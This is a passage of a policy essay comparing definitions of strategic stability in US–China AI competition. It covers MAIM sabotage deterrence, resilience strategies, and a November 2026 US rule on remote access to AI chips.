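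Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, that most AI laboratories have poor security, and that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This is a good answer if the aim is to delay a project, but a weaker one if it is to stop a determined rival permanently. *Against racing to AGI* likewise expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. It warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

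The RAND critics also objected that a country gains little by giving in, because it loses about as much by halting its programme as by having someone destroy it. Suppose a country loses 50 if its AI programme ends, whether by choice or through sabotage, and gains 100 if it achieves dominance. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, carrying on has an expected result of −20, which is better than the −50 from halting. The objection is much weaker if the threat applies only to fully automated research. If the country loses 10 by giving up that kind of research, obeying becomes the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that threats against the riskiest methods would push a rival towards safer ones.

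But such a threat requires a recognisable line, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states could draw one. A government cannot easily make a clear threat against a future capability that it cannot describe, or tell when a rival is reaching the tipping point. If everyone expects an enormous advantage, no punishment may be severe enough to deter. She thinks deterring particular uses of military AI is more realistic, though threats to power supplies, data centres and access to chips might have some effect on development. She also notes that the firms building the systems may not share their governments' aims.

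Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no enemy has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The comparison is limited because a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, while the change from AI-assisted research to automated research may not be. AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development. A rival would have to judge from outside how much of the research people still did.

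Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue instead, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that if China would really strike rather than accept American dominance, the United States has to choose between racing on at the risk of war and negotiating a slower pace for both countries. On that reading, the threat of sabotage is mainly a reason to make an agreement. They also doubt that victims could reliably identify a saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who might carry it out. The saboteur's identity may still matter a great deal afterwards, if a government mistakes an ordinary technical failure for an attack or blames the wrong country.

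Their most general reply is that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is largely true, but a government that has announced a doctrine of sabotage, placed the software for it in its rival's networks and staked its credibility on using it might act on a false alarm that a less prepared government would ignore.

### Hardening instead of exposure

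Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. They would also hide, disperse and protect their AI infrastructure. He thinks the nuclear peace rested on guaranteed retaliation, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making a constant threat of attack the source of safety.

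Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War, where to "ride out" a nuclear attack meant to absorb it before retaliating. They want an AI sector that could withstand disruption, and defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. Their strategy does not try to win the race or to slow it down.

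These proposals define stability mainly by what would produce it. Mazarr's definition is close to Acton's, since he wants each side to be confident that no rival can suddenly impose its will. But Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a heavily protected project as evidence of hostile intentions, at least if its owner had refused to negotiate. Two analysts who both want to avoid a preventive war would therefore disagree about whether the same concrete walls were stabilising.

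Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja mostly about how superintelligence would arrive, a question that no definition of stability can settle. Mazarr expects many small steps, with faster progress in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could produce superintelligence within months or years and leave rivals far behind. If progress is gradual, protecting data centres removes an easy target with little downside, but if it is sudden, the same protection may shield the leader until nobody can stop it.

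Mazarr's policy would also leave both countries racing out of fear if each invests heavily to avoid falling behind. His equivalent of nuclear retaliation is vague. It covers a wide range of tools, and a superintelligent attacker might make their survival uncertain. The promises of restraint he proposes would probably help more, because they address the fear directly.

Other writers on AGI use "stability" more loosely. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, call for an international order with enough stability among competitors for them to prepare for advanced AI. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that nobody can predict AI well enough to gamble on dominance, and prefers "cooperative stability". Sarah Kreps, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), argues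 that developing AGI faster could strengthen strategic stability.

### The chip-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls on advanced AI chips. It has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chip suppliers must get a licence if they know that a data centre, or a linked group of them, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions.

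The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule will protect national security and stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The bureau calls the products "super intelligence" chips. The table shows how each definition of stability in AI competition would classify the rule, and what people using that definition would ask negotiators to measure or limit.

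| Whose definition | Is the rule destabilising? | What negotiators would measure or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acton | Only if China fears that it will give the United States a disabling lead | The gap between the best systems, automated AI research, attacks on AI programmes |
| Warner, first level | Yes, if it gives China a reason to expand its own programme | Computing power and AI spending of every kind |
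| Colby | Only if it tempts a state to attack over less than a vital interest | Which interests and targets are off limits |
| Ford | Only if it makes war more attractive | The likely gains and losses from war, including lost trade |
| Warner, second level | No | Armed attacks |
| Walton and Gray | Possibly, as one strain among many | No single quantity |
| Warner, third level | Yes, if it harms relations | Export controls, investment and diplomacy generally |

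Under Acton's definition, whether the rule is destabilizing depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Writing before the rule, Mazarr found that most reports described Chinese experts as unworried about an approaching moment of strategic defeat. These experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. If that is still the prevailing view, the rule is ordinary competition, even if it annoys Beijing. But if losing access to rented chips persuades Chinese leaders that they are about to fall permanently behind, the rule gives them a reason to rush AI development or consider sabotage.

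Ford's definition also covers changes in China's incentives to avoid a war over Taiwan. Factories on the island make most of the world's advanced chips, and a war would probably stop production. If China could no longer use those chips, even by renting them, it would lose less from that interruption. The effect may be small compared with the other harm a war would do to China.

The rule is easiest to condemn under Warner's third level. China and Russia had already listed export controls among their complaints about global strategic stability in May 2025. An American official could reply that withholding one's own technology is neither an attack nor a threat of one. For the same reason, adding export controls to the list of actions in the AI version of Acton's definition would be a mistake. Almost every trade restriction between rivals would then count, and the definition would no longer single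 out the restrictions that frighten someone into a dangerous response.

### The case for a broad AI definition

Negotiators who used Acton's definition would have the shortest agenda, but it would still be difficult. They could agree not to attack each other's AI programmes and could inspect large data centres. They would find it harder to measure one side's lead, and harder still to decide when that lead became disabling. Although nuclear negotiators could count missiles, they had similar difficulty measuring missile accuracy.

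This difficulty makes the case for a broader definition stronger in AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Lonergan compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that works through everything it is connected to. There is no separate AI force whose size negotiators could limit while the two economies competed freely, because computing power that a hospital uses one month could help design a weapon the next.

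Political relations also matter more when the weapon does not exist yet. A government can examine a missile and work out what it could destroy, but to judge a future superintelligence it has to imagine both what the system could do and what its owner would want. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the language of a race is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand the relationship. RAND's *Infinite Potential* offers some support from a policy exercise, in which how seriously participants considered options that could help American AI but undermine strategic and crisis stability depended on what they believed about the advantage of being first. Players in an exercise are not governments, but Xiao fears that beliefs about a race will affect real decisions in the same way.

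These are strong reasons to study more causes of instability, and Acton's definition allows for them. The stronger reason to add an outcome to the definition is loss of control over AI, which could do as much harm as the war everyone is trying to avoid. Broadening the definition in the usual direction, towards friendlier relations, would not capture it. Two governments that traded freely, trusted each other completely and built a superintelligence together would count as perfectly stable under Warner's third level, but they could still lose control of the superintelligence.
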